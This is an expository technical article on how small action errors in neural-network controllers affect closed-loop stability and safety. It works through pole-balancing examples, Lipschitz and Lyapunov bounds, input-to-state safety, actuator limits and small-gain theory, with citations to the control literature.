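# How small changes in a neural controller's actions affect the safety of the system it controls

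## Why can a small change in a controller's action matter?

A neural controller is a trained neural network that reads the state of a physical system, often many times a second, and chooses the next action, such as a steering angle or a motor torque. Engineers call the network the policy and the physical system the plant. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) names autonomous vehicles, robotic manipulation and power systems among the uses. A network can learn a control law that nobody knows how to write down, but training alone doesn't guarantee how the plant will behave. In a table of methods, *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists the guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward, without a model of the plant) as "none intrinsic".

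Policy and plant form a loop. Write x(t) for the state at step t and u(t) for the action. Then

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)),  u(t) = π(x(t)),

where f is the plant's dynamics, the rule by which a state and an action produce the next state, and π is the policy. Putting the policy into the dynamics gives a single map, g(x) = f(x, π(x)), and the future of the closed loop is just g applied over and over. Real loops are messier. Wind and friction disturb the plant, and the policy reads sensors rather than the true state, so Schoellig and colleagues add one noise term to the dynamics and another to the measurements.

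A pole balancing on a motorised cart makes a good example, and a crude version of it needs only one number. Let x be the pole's tilt from upright, in degrees, and ignore momentum for now. Left alone, the pole leans 20 percent further at each step. By driving under the pole the cart can take off some of that tilt, up to 1 degree a step. So x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), with u between −1 and 1. A sensible policy is u = −0.7x, up to the motor's limit. Near upright the two combine into x(t+1) = 0.5x(t), and each step halves the tilt. (The numbers are invented. A real cart and pole have four state variables, and nobody would need a neural network for this one.)

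A policy's small mistake moves the pole and so changes the network's next input, whereas an image classifier's wrong label has no effect on the next photo. Suppose the pole is upright and the action is off by 0.1 degree, so the next tilt is 0.1 degree instead of 0. If the policy handles small tilts well, the error halves at each step. If the policy was trained only on upright poles and does nothing to correct the tilt, the tilt passes 0.6 degrees ten steps later.

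In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) make the same point statistically. Most learning theory assumes that examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. A policy breaks this assumption because its actions affect what it observes later. A low error rate on a test set therefore applies only to the states in that set, and the policy may soon reach others. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019) encountered the problem in formal verification. Existing tools could certify that a classifier's output stays within bounds for every input in a given range, but they did not account for a network whose outputs affect its later inputs.

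In self-driving research, the distance between a policy's planned path and a human driver's is a poor guide to how well the policy drives. Open-loop evaluation measures this distance on recorded drives, where the policy's plans don't affect what happens next. Closed-loop evaluation lets the policy drive, usually in a simulator. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that open-loop evaluation cannot measure accumulating errors or the policy's ability to recover from them. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites earlier work that found no reliable correlation between distance from the human's path and closed-loop driving scores.

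Recorded data can still be useful. The same study found that open-loop scores which count collisions and departures from the drivable area rank methods much as closed-loop driving does, with a rank correlation of 0.90, though over only eight methods. It suggests that the remaining gap may arise because small deviations compound, but *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists several other causes. Replay tests penalise good manoeuvres that differ from the human's, and recorded traffic does not react. Closed-loop results also depend on the simulator and on the lower-level controller that turns a planned path into steering. Planned paths that are inconsistent from one moment to the next can destabilise the control input, according to *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026).

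An action error is any difference between the action applied and the action intended, and it has many possible causes. Training leaves small errors in the network's outputs. Sensor readings contain noise, and an attacker may alter them. Engineers round the network's numbers so that it fits on a small chip. Computation also takes time, so the action is based on an earlier state of the system.

### Three meanings of "stability"

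People use "stable" to describe at least three properties of a controller, and a controller can have one without the others.

*Output invariance* means that a small change in the input barely changes the action. A draft standard from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC defines stability in roughly this way. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) means something similar when it asks for evidence that a trained model is stable under fluctuations in its input, such as sensor noise.

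*Closed-loop stability* means that the state stays near its target, and usually returns to it, after a disturbance. It depends on both the policy and the plant. If the same network has to balance a shorter pole, whose tilt grows by 80 percent a step without control instead of 20, the tilt grows by 10 percent a step even with the network acting (1.8 − 0.7 = 1.1), and the pole falls.

*Retraining consistency* means that training again with slightly different data or a different random starting point produces a very similar model. EASA has a separate objective for this, which it calls stability of the learning algorithm.

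The pole example shows that output invariance, retraining consistency and stability are different properties. A policy that always outputs zero has perfect output invariance but drops the pole. Two training runs might produce u = −0.7x and u = −1.7x. The stronger policy overshoots and tips the pole to the other side, but both policies halve the size of the tilt at each step, so both loops are stable even though retraining consistency is poor. A training procedure that yields u = −0.1x every time is perfectly consistent, but the pole always falls.

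Control engineers who say "stable" without qualification nearly always mean the closed loop, while machine learning engineers often mean the network's output, so the two groups can easily misunderstand each other. The machine learning handbook from ECSS (2024), the European body for space standards, lists robustness to input variation and robustness of a closed loop driven by a neural network as separate things to verify.

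### Measuring sensitivity and stability

The usual bound on output sensitivity is the **Lipschitz constant**, the smallest number L for which

‖π(x) − π(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Take any two inputs, and the actions differ by at most L times as much as the inputs do. For the pole policy L is 0.7, so misreading the tilt by 0.1 degree shifts the action by at most 0.07. A policy that rounds its output to a few fixed levels has no finite L, because somewhere two almost identical inputs sit on either side of a jump. Wang and colleagues designed their method to work for such policies as well. Note that f appears nowhere in the formula. The Lipschitz constant of a policy describes the network, and on its own it cannot settle whether the pole stays up.

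For the loop itself the standard tool is a **Lyapunov function**, an energy-like quantity V that shrinks along every trajectory. In the version Li and colleagues use, with x̄ for the target state,

V(x̄) = 0,  V(x) > 0 everywhere else,  V(g(x)) − V(x) ≤ −κV(x) for some κ > 0.

Each step reduces the "energy" V by at least a fixed fraction κ, so the state converges to the target. For the pole near upright, V(x) = x² works, because halving the tilt cuts V to a quarter, which gives κ = 0.75. The inequality is useful because it concerns a single step, so nobody has to simulate trajectories far into the future. It is enough to check the inequality at every state in a region that the loop cannot leave, although even this is hard when π is a neural network.

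How large can that region be? The **region of attraction** is the set of all starting states from which the loop gets home:

R = {x(0) : x(t) → x̄ as t → ∞}.

A stable linear system converges from any starting state. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) stresses that nonlinear systems often converge only from a limited region. The pole is nonlinear because its motor has limited power. At a tilt of 4 degrees, the pole leans out to 4.8 and the motor, at full power, pulls it back to 3.8, so it recovers slowly. At 5 degrees, it leans out to 6 and returns to exactly 5. At 5.1 degrees, it ends up farther out than it started. The pole's region of attraction is therefore every tilt strictly between −5 and 5 degrees.

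A small action error can matter when the system is close to a state from which it can't recover. If a pole is tilted 1 degree, a single error of 0.1 is harmless. But at 4.95 degrees, the correct action would bring the pole to 4.94, while the same error would leave it at 5.04, and it would never recover.

Control theorists call a loop globally asymptotically stable if it is stable and returns to its target from every state, and locally asymptotically stable if it is stable but returns only from some neighbourhood of the target. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) defines both for loops with a neural controller. In practice, engineers rarely know the full region from which a loop returns, so they settle for an inner estimate, a smaller region from which they can prove that it returns. *Synthesis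 and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller* (2025) takes this approach for a two-wheeled inverted pendulum, which works like a self-balancing scooter. It starts with a network whose loop is not known to be stable, then searches for a Lyapunov function. The loop may also return from states outside the inner estimate, but the proof does not cover them.

Everything so far describes a loop that takes one knock and then runs in peace. Action errors may arrive at every step, and for them the natural notion is **incremental input-to-state stability**, which compares two trajectories of the same system under different inputs. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, use a strong, exponential form of it. For some C ≥ 1 and some ρ between 0 and 1,

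‖x(t+1) − x′(t+1)‖ ≤ Cρᵗ ‖x(1) − x′(1)‖ + Σ Cρᵗ⁻ᵏ ‖u(k) − u′(k)‖,

with the sum running over the steps k = 1, …, t. The gap between the trajectories is at most a fading memory of their different starts plus a fading memory of their different inputs. For a closed loop, u and u′ stand for whatever gets added on top of the policy's own action. Set u′ to zero and u is the action error. Near upright the pole has C = 1 and ρ = 0.5, so an error of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the gap at the next step, then 0.05, then 0.025. The definition asks for this from any two states whatever, which is a lot. The pole satisfies it only while the motor stays within its limit.

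Plain input-to-state stability instead limits the state's distance from a fixed target. In the form that Schoellig and colleagues give, that distance is at most a term that depends on the starting state and fades over time, plus a term that depends on the largest disturbance so far. The incremental version is more convenient for a car following a bend, which has no fixed target, and for comparing a flawed policy with the one its designers intended.

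### Stability and safety

A control loop is safe if its state never enters a forbidden set, such as states where the system has collided with something, is on the wrong side of the road, or has tilted beyond some limit. Safety is a different requirement from stability because it covers every state the system passes through, not just where it ends up.

A control loop can be stable and still unsafe. Suppose the pole has momentum. Let x be its tilt in degrees and v the change in tilt per step, and suppose that a policy leaves the loop obeying x(t+1) = x(t) + v(t) and v(t+1) = 0.4v(t) − 0.2x(t). Someone knocks the upright pole so that it starts moving at 2 degrees a step. The tilt over the next steps is 2, 2.8, 2.7, 2.1, 1.3 and 0.6 degrees; then the pole swings about half a degree to the other side and comes to rest. The loop is stable by any textbook definition, but if the pole carries an open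 cup that spills at 2.5 degrees, the water spills by the second step. Similarly, a lane-keeping car that always returns to the centre of its lane can clip the kerb first. A loop can also be safe without settling, as when the pole rocks forever between −1 and 1 degree and the cup doesn't spill.

Checking that the current state is allowed is also not enough. Schoellig and colleagues point out that some states satisfy every constraint but lead to a violation that no action can prevent. If the forbidden boundary for the simpler pole is at 8 degrees, a tilt of 6 degrees is still allowed. But even with the motor at full power, the tilt grows to 6.2, 6.4 and 6.7 degrees and passes 8 on the seventh step, so no policy can prevent the violation.

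What safety needs is an **invariant set**, a set S that the loop never leaves once inside:

if x(0) is in S, then x(t) is in S for every t ≥ 0.

If S contains no forbidden state, a system that starts in S stays safe forever. For the simpler pole, the tilts from −4 to 4 degrees form such a set. From 4 degrees, the motor brings the pole back to 3.8, so an action error of up to 0.2 at every step cannot push it out of the set. Wang and colleagues certify neural policies this way, using a set that the system never leaves even if an adversary perturbs the loop at every step.

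A Lyapunov function provides invariant sets with almost no extra work. Since V never rises, a trajectory that starts with V(x) ≤ c keeps V(x) ≤ c. Li and colleagues note that the decrease must hold throughout the set and that no step may jump out of the region where they checked it. A stability proof can therefore also prove safety if one of these level sets contains all the starting states and none of the forbidden ones. No level set works for the pole with the cup, because any invariant set that contains the pole's state just after the knock also contains the tilt of 2.8 degrees that follows two steps later.

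## How far does a small action error push the system off course?

An action error pushes the state off its intended path, and a stable loop pulls it back. If errors keep coming, the deviation grows until the pull at each step is as large as the push. Let e(t) be the deviation at step t and ρ the contraction rate, and suppose that each action error moves the next state by at most δ. Then

|e(t+1)| ≤ ρ|e(t)| + δ.

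Starting from no deviation at all, the state can be off by δ after one step, by δ + ρδ after two and by δ + ρδ + ρ²δ after three. This is a geometric series, so

|e(t)| ≤ δ(1 − ρᵗ)/(1 − ρ) < δ/(1 − ρ).

Any initial deviation e(0) adds ρᵗ|e(0)|, which decays over time. If the inputs never differ by more than δ, incremental input-to-state stability gives the same bound multiplied by its constant C.

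Without control, the state of the plant x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t) grows by 10 percent a step. If we ignore motor limits for now, the policy u = −0.3x gives ρ = 0.8, so action errors of up to 0.01 move the state at most 0.01/(1 − 0.8) = 0.05 from where it would be without them. The weaker policy u = −0.11x also stabilises the plant, but it gives ρ = 0.99, so the same errors can move the state by up to 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1.0, twenty times as far.

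If the loop factor is one or more, the deviation can grow without limit. The table shows how far the state deviates when the action is 0.01 too high at every step.

| Policy | Loop factor | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = −0.3x | 0.80 | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| u = −0.11x | 0.99 | 0.096 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| u = −0.1x | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| u = −0.09x | 1.01 | 0.10 | 1.7 | 144 |

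A ten-step test would barely distinguish the last three policies, even though one is stable and another is off by 144 after 500 steps.

An error that always has the same sign is the worst case. If the error at each step is instead +0.01 or −0.01 at random, with equal probability, the errors mostly cancel, and the typical deviation (its standard deviation) is only 0.017 for the loop with factor 0.8 and 0.071 for the loop with factor 0.99. But a trained network's error is a fixed function of the state. If the state stays in one place, the network repeats the same error, so the worst case is realistic.

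The tutorial *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) proves the bound for nonlinear systems with many state variables. In these systems, a deviation can grow for a few steps even when the loop is contracting, as when the knocked pole swung out to 2.8 degrees before coming back. The tutorial therefore measures deviations in stretched coordinates, chosen so that the deviations shrink at every step. Converting back to the original coordinates multiplies the bound by the ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest. Without contraction, the only bound the tutorial gives grows exponentially with time.

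With several state variables, the direction of the push matters too. In *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, Lippi (2026) considers a network that adds its output to that of a conventional stabilising controller. To a first approximation, errors in the network's parameters shift the state by (I − Φ)⁻¹Λθ̃, where θ̃ is the parameter error, Λ converts it into a push on the state, and the matrix Φ plays the same role as ρ. Suppose that each step multiplies one state variable by 0.8 and another, independently, by 0.99. A steady push of 0.01 on the first variable then shifts it by 0.05, while the same push on the second shifts it by 1.0.

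### The size of an error and its slope

Suppose a network has learned the policy u = −0.3x almost perfectly, except for a small ripple of 0.01·sin(50x). The loop becomes

x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + 0.01·sin(50x(t)).

The ripple never exceeds 0.01, so the bound still holds and the state ends up within 0.05 of the origin, but it doesn't settle at the origin. For small x, sin(50x) is roughly 50x, so the ripple acts like an extra 0.5x and the loop factor near the origin is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. A state that starts at 0.001 therefore grows by about 30 percent a step at first. After about twenty steps it is close to 0.0425, where the pull of 0.2x toward the origin balances the ripple, and it stays there. A state that starts on the negative side ends at −0.0425.

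A constant error of 0.01 has zero slope, so the loop still contracts by a factor of 0.8 each step, but towards 0.05 instead of 0. An error of 0.15x is zero at the origin, so the resting point stays at 0, but the loop factor rises to 0.95. Further errors of 0.01 can then push the state up to 0.2 from the origin, instead of 0.05.

The contraction tutorial handles both effects by assuming that the learning error is at most ε₀ + ε₁|e|, a constant part plus a part that grows with the deviation. For a scalar loop like this one, the same reasoning gives

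|e| ≤ ε₀/(1 − ρ − ε₁) in the long run, provided that ρ + ε₁ < 1.

The constant part sets the width of the tube around the intended path, while the proportional part uses up the contraction that keeps the tube narrow. The ripple fits the assumption in two ways. With ε₀ = 0.01 and ε₁ = 0 the formula gives 0.05, which is correct. With ε₀ = 0 and ε₁ = 0.5 the condition fails, because 0.8 + 0.5 exceeds one, and so there is no proof that the state reaches the origin. (It doesn't.)

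A ripple of 0.0001·sin(5000x) has the same slope as before and also makes the origin unstable, but the state then stays within 0.0005 of the origin, which would be good enough for most machines. A large slope error does serious damage when it extends over a wide range of states, because then nothing nearby stops the state from moving farther from the origin.

### Nonlinear plants

The nonlinear version of the bound compares a network with a controller that is known to work. In *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability* (Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang, 2021), that controller is the optimal controller u*, which minimises an accumulated penalty on distance from the target and control effort. Computing u* requires solving a boundary-value problem for each starting state, which is too slow to do while the plant is running. The paper's method is therefore to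 solve many of these problems in advance and train a network û to reproduce the solutions.

Let δ now be the largest error ‖û(x) − u*(x)‖ in a ball of radius r around the target. If the loop under u* converges exponentially and δ is small enough, then every trajectory of the network's loop that starts close enough to the target is *ultimately bounded*, meaning that after some finite time it enters and stays in a small ball around the target whose radius is proportional to δ.

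The proof works in continuous time and uses a Lyapunov function W for the optimal loop. Under the optimal controller u*, W falls at a rate of at least k₃‖x‖². An error of up to δ in the network's action can slow this fall by at most k₄L‖x‖δ, where L measures how strongly the plant responds to its input and k₄ measures how steep W is. Far from the target, the squared term is larger, so W keeps falling. At distances of around k₄Lδ/k₃, the error can cancel the fall, and progress towards the target may stop.

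The result requires a small δ because a nonlinear plant may contract only near its target. Lippi's test plant, a simple model of an exoskeleton joint, is an example. Without noise and under the policy u = −0.25x (not the one Lippi uses), the loop is x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + 0.15x(t)³. The contraction rate near zero is 0.8, so δ/(1 − ρ) gives a deviation of 0.40 for a constant error of 0.08. The state actually settles at about 0.49, because the cubic term weakens the contraction. For an error of 0.1 the formula gives 0.50, but the state keeps growing until it hits the joint's end stop at 5 radians.

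In *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations*, Mestres, Cortés and Sontag (2025) trained a network to approximate a controller that steers a point around three circular obstacles to the origin. In simulation, the exact controller took the point to the origin, while the network on its own took it only to a small neighbourhood of the origin.

### Accurate networks that fail to stabilise

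Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang also tested whether accurate networks stabilise a plant in practice, using an unstable, fluid-like equation with 64 state variables and two controls. They trained networks on sets of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 optimal trajectories, ten networks for each size, each with new data and new starting weights. They measured accuracy on 66,060 points from 400 separate trajectories. Each network then controlled the plant in 100 simulations, all starting at the edge of the region that the training data covered, and they recorded the worst final distance from the target.

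Standard networks needed high test accuracy to keep the plant even near its target. Better accuracy improved stability on average, but some very accurate networks still failed. One followed the optimal trajectory closely until about time 15 and then became unstable.

Other networks tested add a correction to a built-in linear controller, a standard design called a linear quadratic regulator (LQR). In two new designs of this kind, the correction is zero at the target, so the target is always a resting point. Every controller of these two designs stabilised the plant, including those with very low test accuracy. An older design with a built-in LQR but no guaranteed resting point at the target failed only twice.

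Inaccurate networks succeeded where accurate ones failed, which suggests that the policy's slope near the target matters more here than its average error. This is because the built-in LQR supplies roughly the right slope however training goes. In a follow-up, *Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability*, Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2022) make the slope exactly right by subtracting the correction's own slope at the target, so that the whole controller matches the LQR there. The loop is then locally stable even if training goes badly, though the guarantee may cover only a small region. The problem they set out to fix also appeared in a second system, a simulated fixed-wing drone. Under a standard network, the drone tracked the optimal path, then suddenly destabilised and eventually settled in the wrong state.

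The results from the two simulated plants show that a good test score can't replace a closed-loop test. But two plants are too few to establish how common such failures are, and the 2021 paper describes the share of failing networks only as surprisingly large.

### Why average error does not limit the worst error

The stability result depends on the largest error anywhere in a region, whereas a test set gives the average error over sampled points. An error of 0.5 at one test point in a thousand adds only 0.0005 to the average, but if the control loop amplifies deviations near that point, reaching it once may be enough to cause a failure.

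A network's largest error can be far greater than its average error, even when the network has only one input. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) trained a network on 1,000 samples of a wavy curve. Its average error was 0.0028, but its largest was 0.19, almost seventy times as much.

Reporting the largest error on the test set helps, but only if some test point lands near the worst state. For N independent test points, Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues derive

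Pr(δ > δ_N + ε) = Fᴺ,

where δ_N is the largest error found and F is the probability that a single random point has an error more than ε below the true maximum. With many state variables F can be extremely close to one. Suppose that the large errors all lie in a region half as wide as the domain in each of 64 dimensions. The region then fills 1/2⁶⁴ of the domain, and 66,060 uniformly random points have about 4 chances in 10¹⁵ of hitting it even once. The authors therefore prefer to search for the worst error with an optimisation method.

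More training data isn't a general remedy either. Berner and colleagues prove that, for some classes of networks, the number of samples needed to guarantee a given accuracy *everywhere* grows exponentially with the number of inputs, whatever the training algorithm and however it chooses its samples. In one of their examples, with 15 inputs and seven layers, the number of samples exceeds the estimated number of atoms in the universe. The number needed for good average accuracy grows only polynomially. The theorem assumes, though, that nothing is known about the target function except what kind of network could represent it. An engineer often knows more, for instance that the desired controller is smooth.

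Such knowledge can yield a worst-case bound. The contraction tutorial notes that if the network and the desired controller have Lipschitz constants L₁ and L₂, the error at any state within distance r of a training point is at most the largest training error plus (L₁ + L₂)r. For example, if the constants add up to 2 and every state is within 0.005 of a training point, the second term is 0.01. But keeping r small takes exponentially more training points as state variables are added. Some methods directly certify the worst-case error of networks that imitate predictive controllers, as a later section explains.

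### From deviation to safety

If action errors of 0.01 can push the state up to 0.05 off course, they are harmless when the nearest forbidden state is 0.06 away. If that state is 0.04 away, a constant error of 0.01 is enough to cause a violation.

*Input-to-state safety* extends this reasoning to nonlinear plants. Describe the safe set by a function h that is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. A controller keeps the state in the set if it never lets h fall faster than a rate that shrinks to zero as h does, so that the state may approach the boundary but not cross it. Control theorists call h a control barrier function if some action can always achieve this. Now add an error of at most δ to the action. The loop is input-to-state safe if the state is sure to stay in the larger set

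C_δ = {x : h(x) ≥ −γ(δ)},

where γ(δ) is zero when there is no error and rises with δ. The guaranteed set extends past the old boundary, so an engineer who wants to keep the original boundary has to design for a smaller safe set and leave the difference as a buffer.

Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, note that engineers had been adding safety buffers with no theory for how large to make them. In earlier lane-keeping work, small sensing errors had pushed cars out of narrow lanes.

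A controller that is safe without errors can become unsafe when its action is wrong, depending on how close the state is to the boundary. In one example, the system is dx/dt = −x + x²u, and the state x must stay at or below 2. The action u = 0 is safe because x decays. If an error changes the action to 1, then from x = 2 the state increases at −2 + 4 = 2 units per second and grows without limit. From x = 0.9, the same error gives a rate of −0.9 + 0.81 = −0.09, so the state still decays.

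Kolathaya and Ames restore a guarantee with the controller u = −x², which keeps x below 2 + δ²/4 for an action error of size δ, or below 2.25 for an error of 1. The bound is conservative, because a constant error of 1 doesn't push x past 2 under this controller.

A thinner buffer usually means worse performance. In *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*, Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2021) analyse a system that can be read as a vehicle approaching an obstacle, where x₁ is the gap, x₂ is the speed and safety means x₁ ≥ x₂. Their original controller stops the vehicle at a gap of 1, but an error that swings between −3 and 3 repeatedly pushes the state out of the safe set. Adding a constant braking term 1/ε keeps x₁ − x₂ above −εδ²/4 for errors of size up to δ. With δ = 3, the violation can reach 2.25 when ε = 1, but only 0.225 when ε = 0.1. However,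 even without any error, the vehicle now stops at a gap of 2 when ε = 1 and 11 when ε = 0.1. Alan and colleagues reduce this trade-off by letting ε vary with h, so that the extra braking is strong near the boundary and weak far from it. They apply the method to cruise control for a heavy truck.

Mestres and colleagues apply input-to-state safety to neural networks that approximate a controller. If a network stays within σ of a safe and stabilising controller at every state in a region, and the underlying Lyapunov and barrier functions tolerate input errors, then the network's closed loop is close to stable and close to safe. The system may still collide if the buffer is smaller than γ(σ). The guarantee also depends on the worst-case error. A large enough network can make σ arbitrarily small, but training doesn't ensure this. Alternatively, a final layer can move each output to the nearest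 action that satisfies the stability and safety inequalities. The inequalities then hold exactly, whatever the network's error, but the controller is no longer smooth.

### What actuator limits change

If the motor in the earlier plant x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t) can deliver only actions between −1 and 1, the policy u = −0.3x calls for actions outside that range when |x| exceeds 3.33. As with the pole, this limits the region of attraction, here to the states between −10 and 10.

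When the state is between 3.33 and 10, the loop still brings it back but no longer contracts. Any two nearby trajectories in this range receive the same action, so the gap between them grows by 10 percent per step. For runs that start at 9.0 and 9.1, the gap widens to about 0.72 over 21 steps before it begins to close. The bound of 0.05 therefore applies only near the origin, where the motor is not at full power.

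The motor's limit can absorb an error in the network's output, but not one in the motor itself. At x = 8 the policy outputs −2.4, which the motor limits to −1. If the network outputs −2.39 instead, the motor still delivers −1, so the error has no effect. But if the motor delivers −0.99, the full error reaches the plant. Repeated at every step, it moves the point of no return from 10 to 9.9, so an error of 0.01 shrinks the recoverable range by 0.1.

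Limiting the action protects a plant that is stable without control. If the plant were x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t), no network could push the state from the origin past 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, because no action exceeds 1.

Actuator limits also weaken the safety guarantees above. The barrier condition that Alan and colleagues use allows actions of any size, and with ε = 0.1 their controller adds 10 units of braking. If the brakes can't supply that much, the guarantee no longer holds. Mestres and colleagues can include actuator limits as extra inequalities on the action, but their controller exists only at states where some action satisfies all of the inequalities.

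## Does a less sensitive policy make the loop more stable?

Whether a less sensitive policy makes the loop more stable depends on the plant. If a policy has Lipschitz constant L, a sensor error of size η can change its action by at most Lη, so a small L limits how strongly the policy responds to sensor errors. To guarantee tolerance to noisy observations, *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) limits the Lipschitz constant of a network that copies an expert. But some plants can't be stabilized without a sensitive policy.

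### Stable plants and the small-gain theorem

The best argument for low sensitivity is the small-gain theorem, which George Zames proved in 1966. A system's gain is the largest factor by which it can magnify a signal, where the size of a signal is the square root of the sum of its squared values over time. If two systems are each stable on their own and the product of their gains is less than one, the loop they form is also stable, because a disturbance shrinks on every trip around the loop.

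Take the plant x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t), which halves its state at each step without control. A constant input of 1 pushes the state to 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, and the plant magnifies no other input more than this, so its gain is 2. A policy that outputs zero at the target has a gain of at most L. The loop is therefore stable if 2L < 1, which means that any policy with a Lipschitz constant below 0.5 will do. One line confirms it:

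|x(t+1)| ≤ 0.5|x(t)| + L|x(t)| = (0.5 + L)|x(t)|.

An engineer needs to know nothing else about the network, neither its size nor how anyone trained it.

If only L is known, the limit of 0.5 is exact, since u = 0.5x gives x(t+1) = x(t) and a nonzero state never returns to zero. *The converse of the passivity and small-gain theorems for input-output maps* (2017) proves for a broad class of linear plants that when the small-gain condition fails, no single bound covers every loop that the gain limit permits. The system that causes this failure can be as simple as multiplication by a constant, according to *Localization Phenomena in Large-Scale Networked Systems* (2024), although the theorem may be too cautious when engineers know more about the other system than its gain limit.

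Designers usually know more about a policy than how sensitive it is, starting with the sign of its response. Under u = −kx, the loop factor is 0.5 − k, so the loop is stable for every k between −0.5 and 1.5. A policy that pushes the state back towards the target can therefore be up to three times as sensitive as the theorem allows.

Two policies with the same L can also differ greatly in how well they reject errors. Both u = 0.4x and u = −0.4x have L = 0.4, but their loop factors are 0.9 and 0.1. A constant action error of δ = 0.01 displaces the state by δ/(1 − ρ), which is 0.1 in the first loop and 0.011 in the second. With no control at all, the displacement is 0.02.

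### Unstable plants need a minimum of sensitivity

The small-gain theorem doesn't cover the plant x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t), because the plant is unstable on its own. Under u = −kx its loop factor is 1.1 − k, so the feedback slope k must lie between 0.1 and 2.1. Above 2.1 the policy overshoots by more at each step, and below 0.1 it corrects too little to stop the growth. The lower limit applies to any network. If L is less than 0.1, the gap between any two trajectories grows at every step by a factor of at least 1.1 − L, which is more than one. The shorter pole in the first section fell for the same reason, since it needed a slope above 0.8 and the policy had 0.7.

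A controller that remembers past readings needs at least as much gain to stabilise the plant above as one without memory. *Exact Instability Radius of Discrete-Time LTI Systems* (Kao, Khong and colleagues, 2024) studies the smallest gain with which a stable controller, with or without memory, can stabilise an unstable linear plant. This gain is never below 1/‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the peak of the plant's frequency response. For the plant above, the peak is 1/|1 − 1.1| = 10, so the minimum gain is 0.1. The large-gain theorem, a 1997 counterpart to Zames's result, extends the principle, which is that stabilising an unstable plant takes a loop gain of at least one, to nonlinear plants.

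Some plants need a gain above 1/‖g‖. Kao and colleagues give the example of magnetic levitation, in which a magnet holds an object in the air. They prove that every stable digital controller for their model needs a gain strictly above this floor. If the magnet's electrical lag is negligible, the excess shrinks to zero as the sampling rate increases. *Robust Instability Radius for Networked Dynamical Systems* (2026) extends the definition to networks of interacting systems and looks for bounds on the minimum.

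On an unstable plant, low sensitivity can even magnify the sensor errors it is meant to suppress. Suppose the policy reads x + η instead of x. If η is constant, the state settles at a distance of kη/(k − 0.1) from the target. The table compares this distance with the standard deviation of the state when the error's sign is random at each step.

| Policy | Constant misreading of 0.01 | Random misreadings of ±0.01 |
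|---|---|---|
| u = −0.11x | 0.11 | 0.008 |
| u = −0.3x | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| u = −1.1x | 0.011 | 0.011 |

The least sensitive policy reacts least to each measurement error, but its loop also takes the longest to recover from one. It performs ten times worse than the most sensitive policy when the measurement error is constant. When the errors are random, the policy with intermediate sensitivity performs best.

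### The direction of the response

In a plant with one state variable, the direction of a correction is either plus or minus. In larger plants with delays, timing matters too, because a correction that arrives half a cycle late pushes the wrong way. Engineers describe this timing by the phase of the response at each frequency. *Compositional small-gain and small-phase stability analysis* (2026) combines conditions on gain and phase, which can certify the stability of some loops whose gain is too high for the small-gain theorem.

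The same paper distinguishes loops that stay stable under any decrease in gain from loops that stay stable under any increase. The plant x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t) under the policy u = −0.3x belongs to neither group. It stays stable when the policy's gain is multiplied by any factor between 1/3 and 7. Halving the policy's sensitivity therefore keeps the loop stable, but dividing it by four makes the loop unstable.

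So a low Lipschitz constant is no certificate of stability, let alone of safety. The plant and the direction of the response matter as much as its size. (A later section describes two plants that need opposite feedback.)

### Policies that jump

A policy can also stabilise a plant without a finite Lipschitz constant. For the plant x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t), let the policy be u = −0.3x when |x| is at most 1, and u = −x otherwise. The action jumps from −0.3 to −1 at x = 1, so no finite Lipschitz constant exists. But each step multiplies the state by 0.8 when |x| is at most 1 and by 0.1 otherwise, so the state shrinks by at least 20 percent at every step from any starting point.

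Some plants cannot be stabilised by a policy that reads only the current state unless its action jumps at some states. One example is a wheeled robot that can roll and turn but not slide sideways. It has three state variables, two for position and one for heading, but only two controls. *Discontinuous Dynamical Systems* (2009) presents a theorem by Roger Brockett which implies that no continuous feedback of the current state can stabilise such a robot. A policy with a finite Lipschitz constant is continuous, so if it reads only the current state, it cannot reliably return the robot to a chosen position and heading.

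*Stability and stabilization* explains the obstacle with a single state variable, x. To bring x back to zero, the policy must make the state's velocity negative when x is positive and positive when x is negative. A continuous policy passes through every small velocity in between, so the plant must be capable of all of them. The same requirement applies with more state variables, and the robot fails it because it cannot move purely sideways, however slowly, when it faces straight ahead. Kappos (2022), in *Topological Necessary Conditions for Control Dynamics*, notes that discontinuous feedback easily stabilises many systems that continuous feedback cannot.

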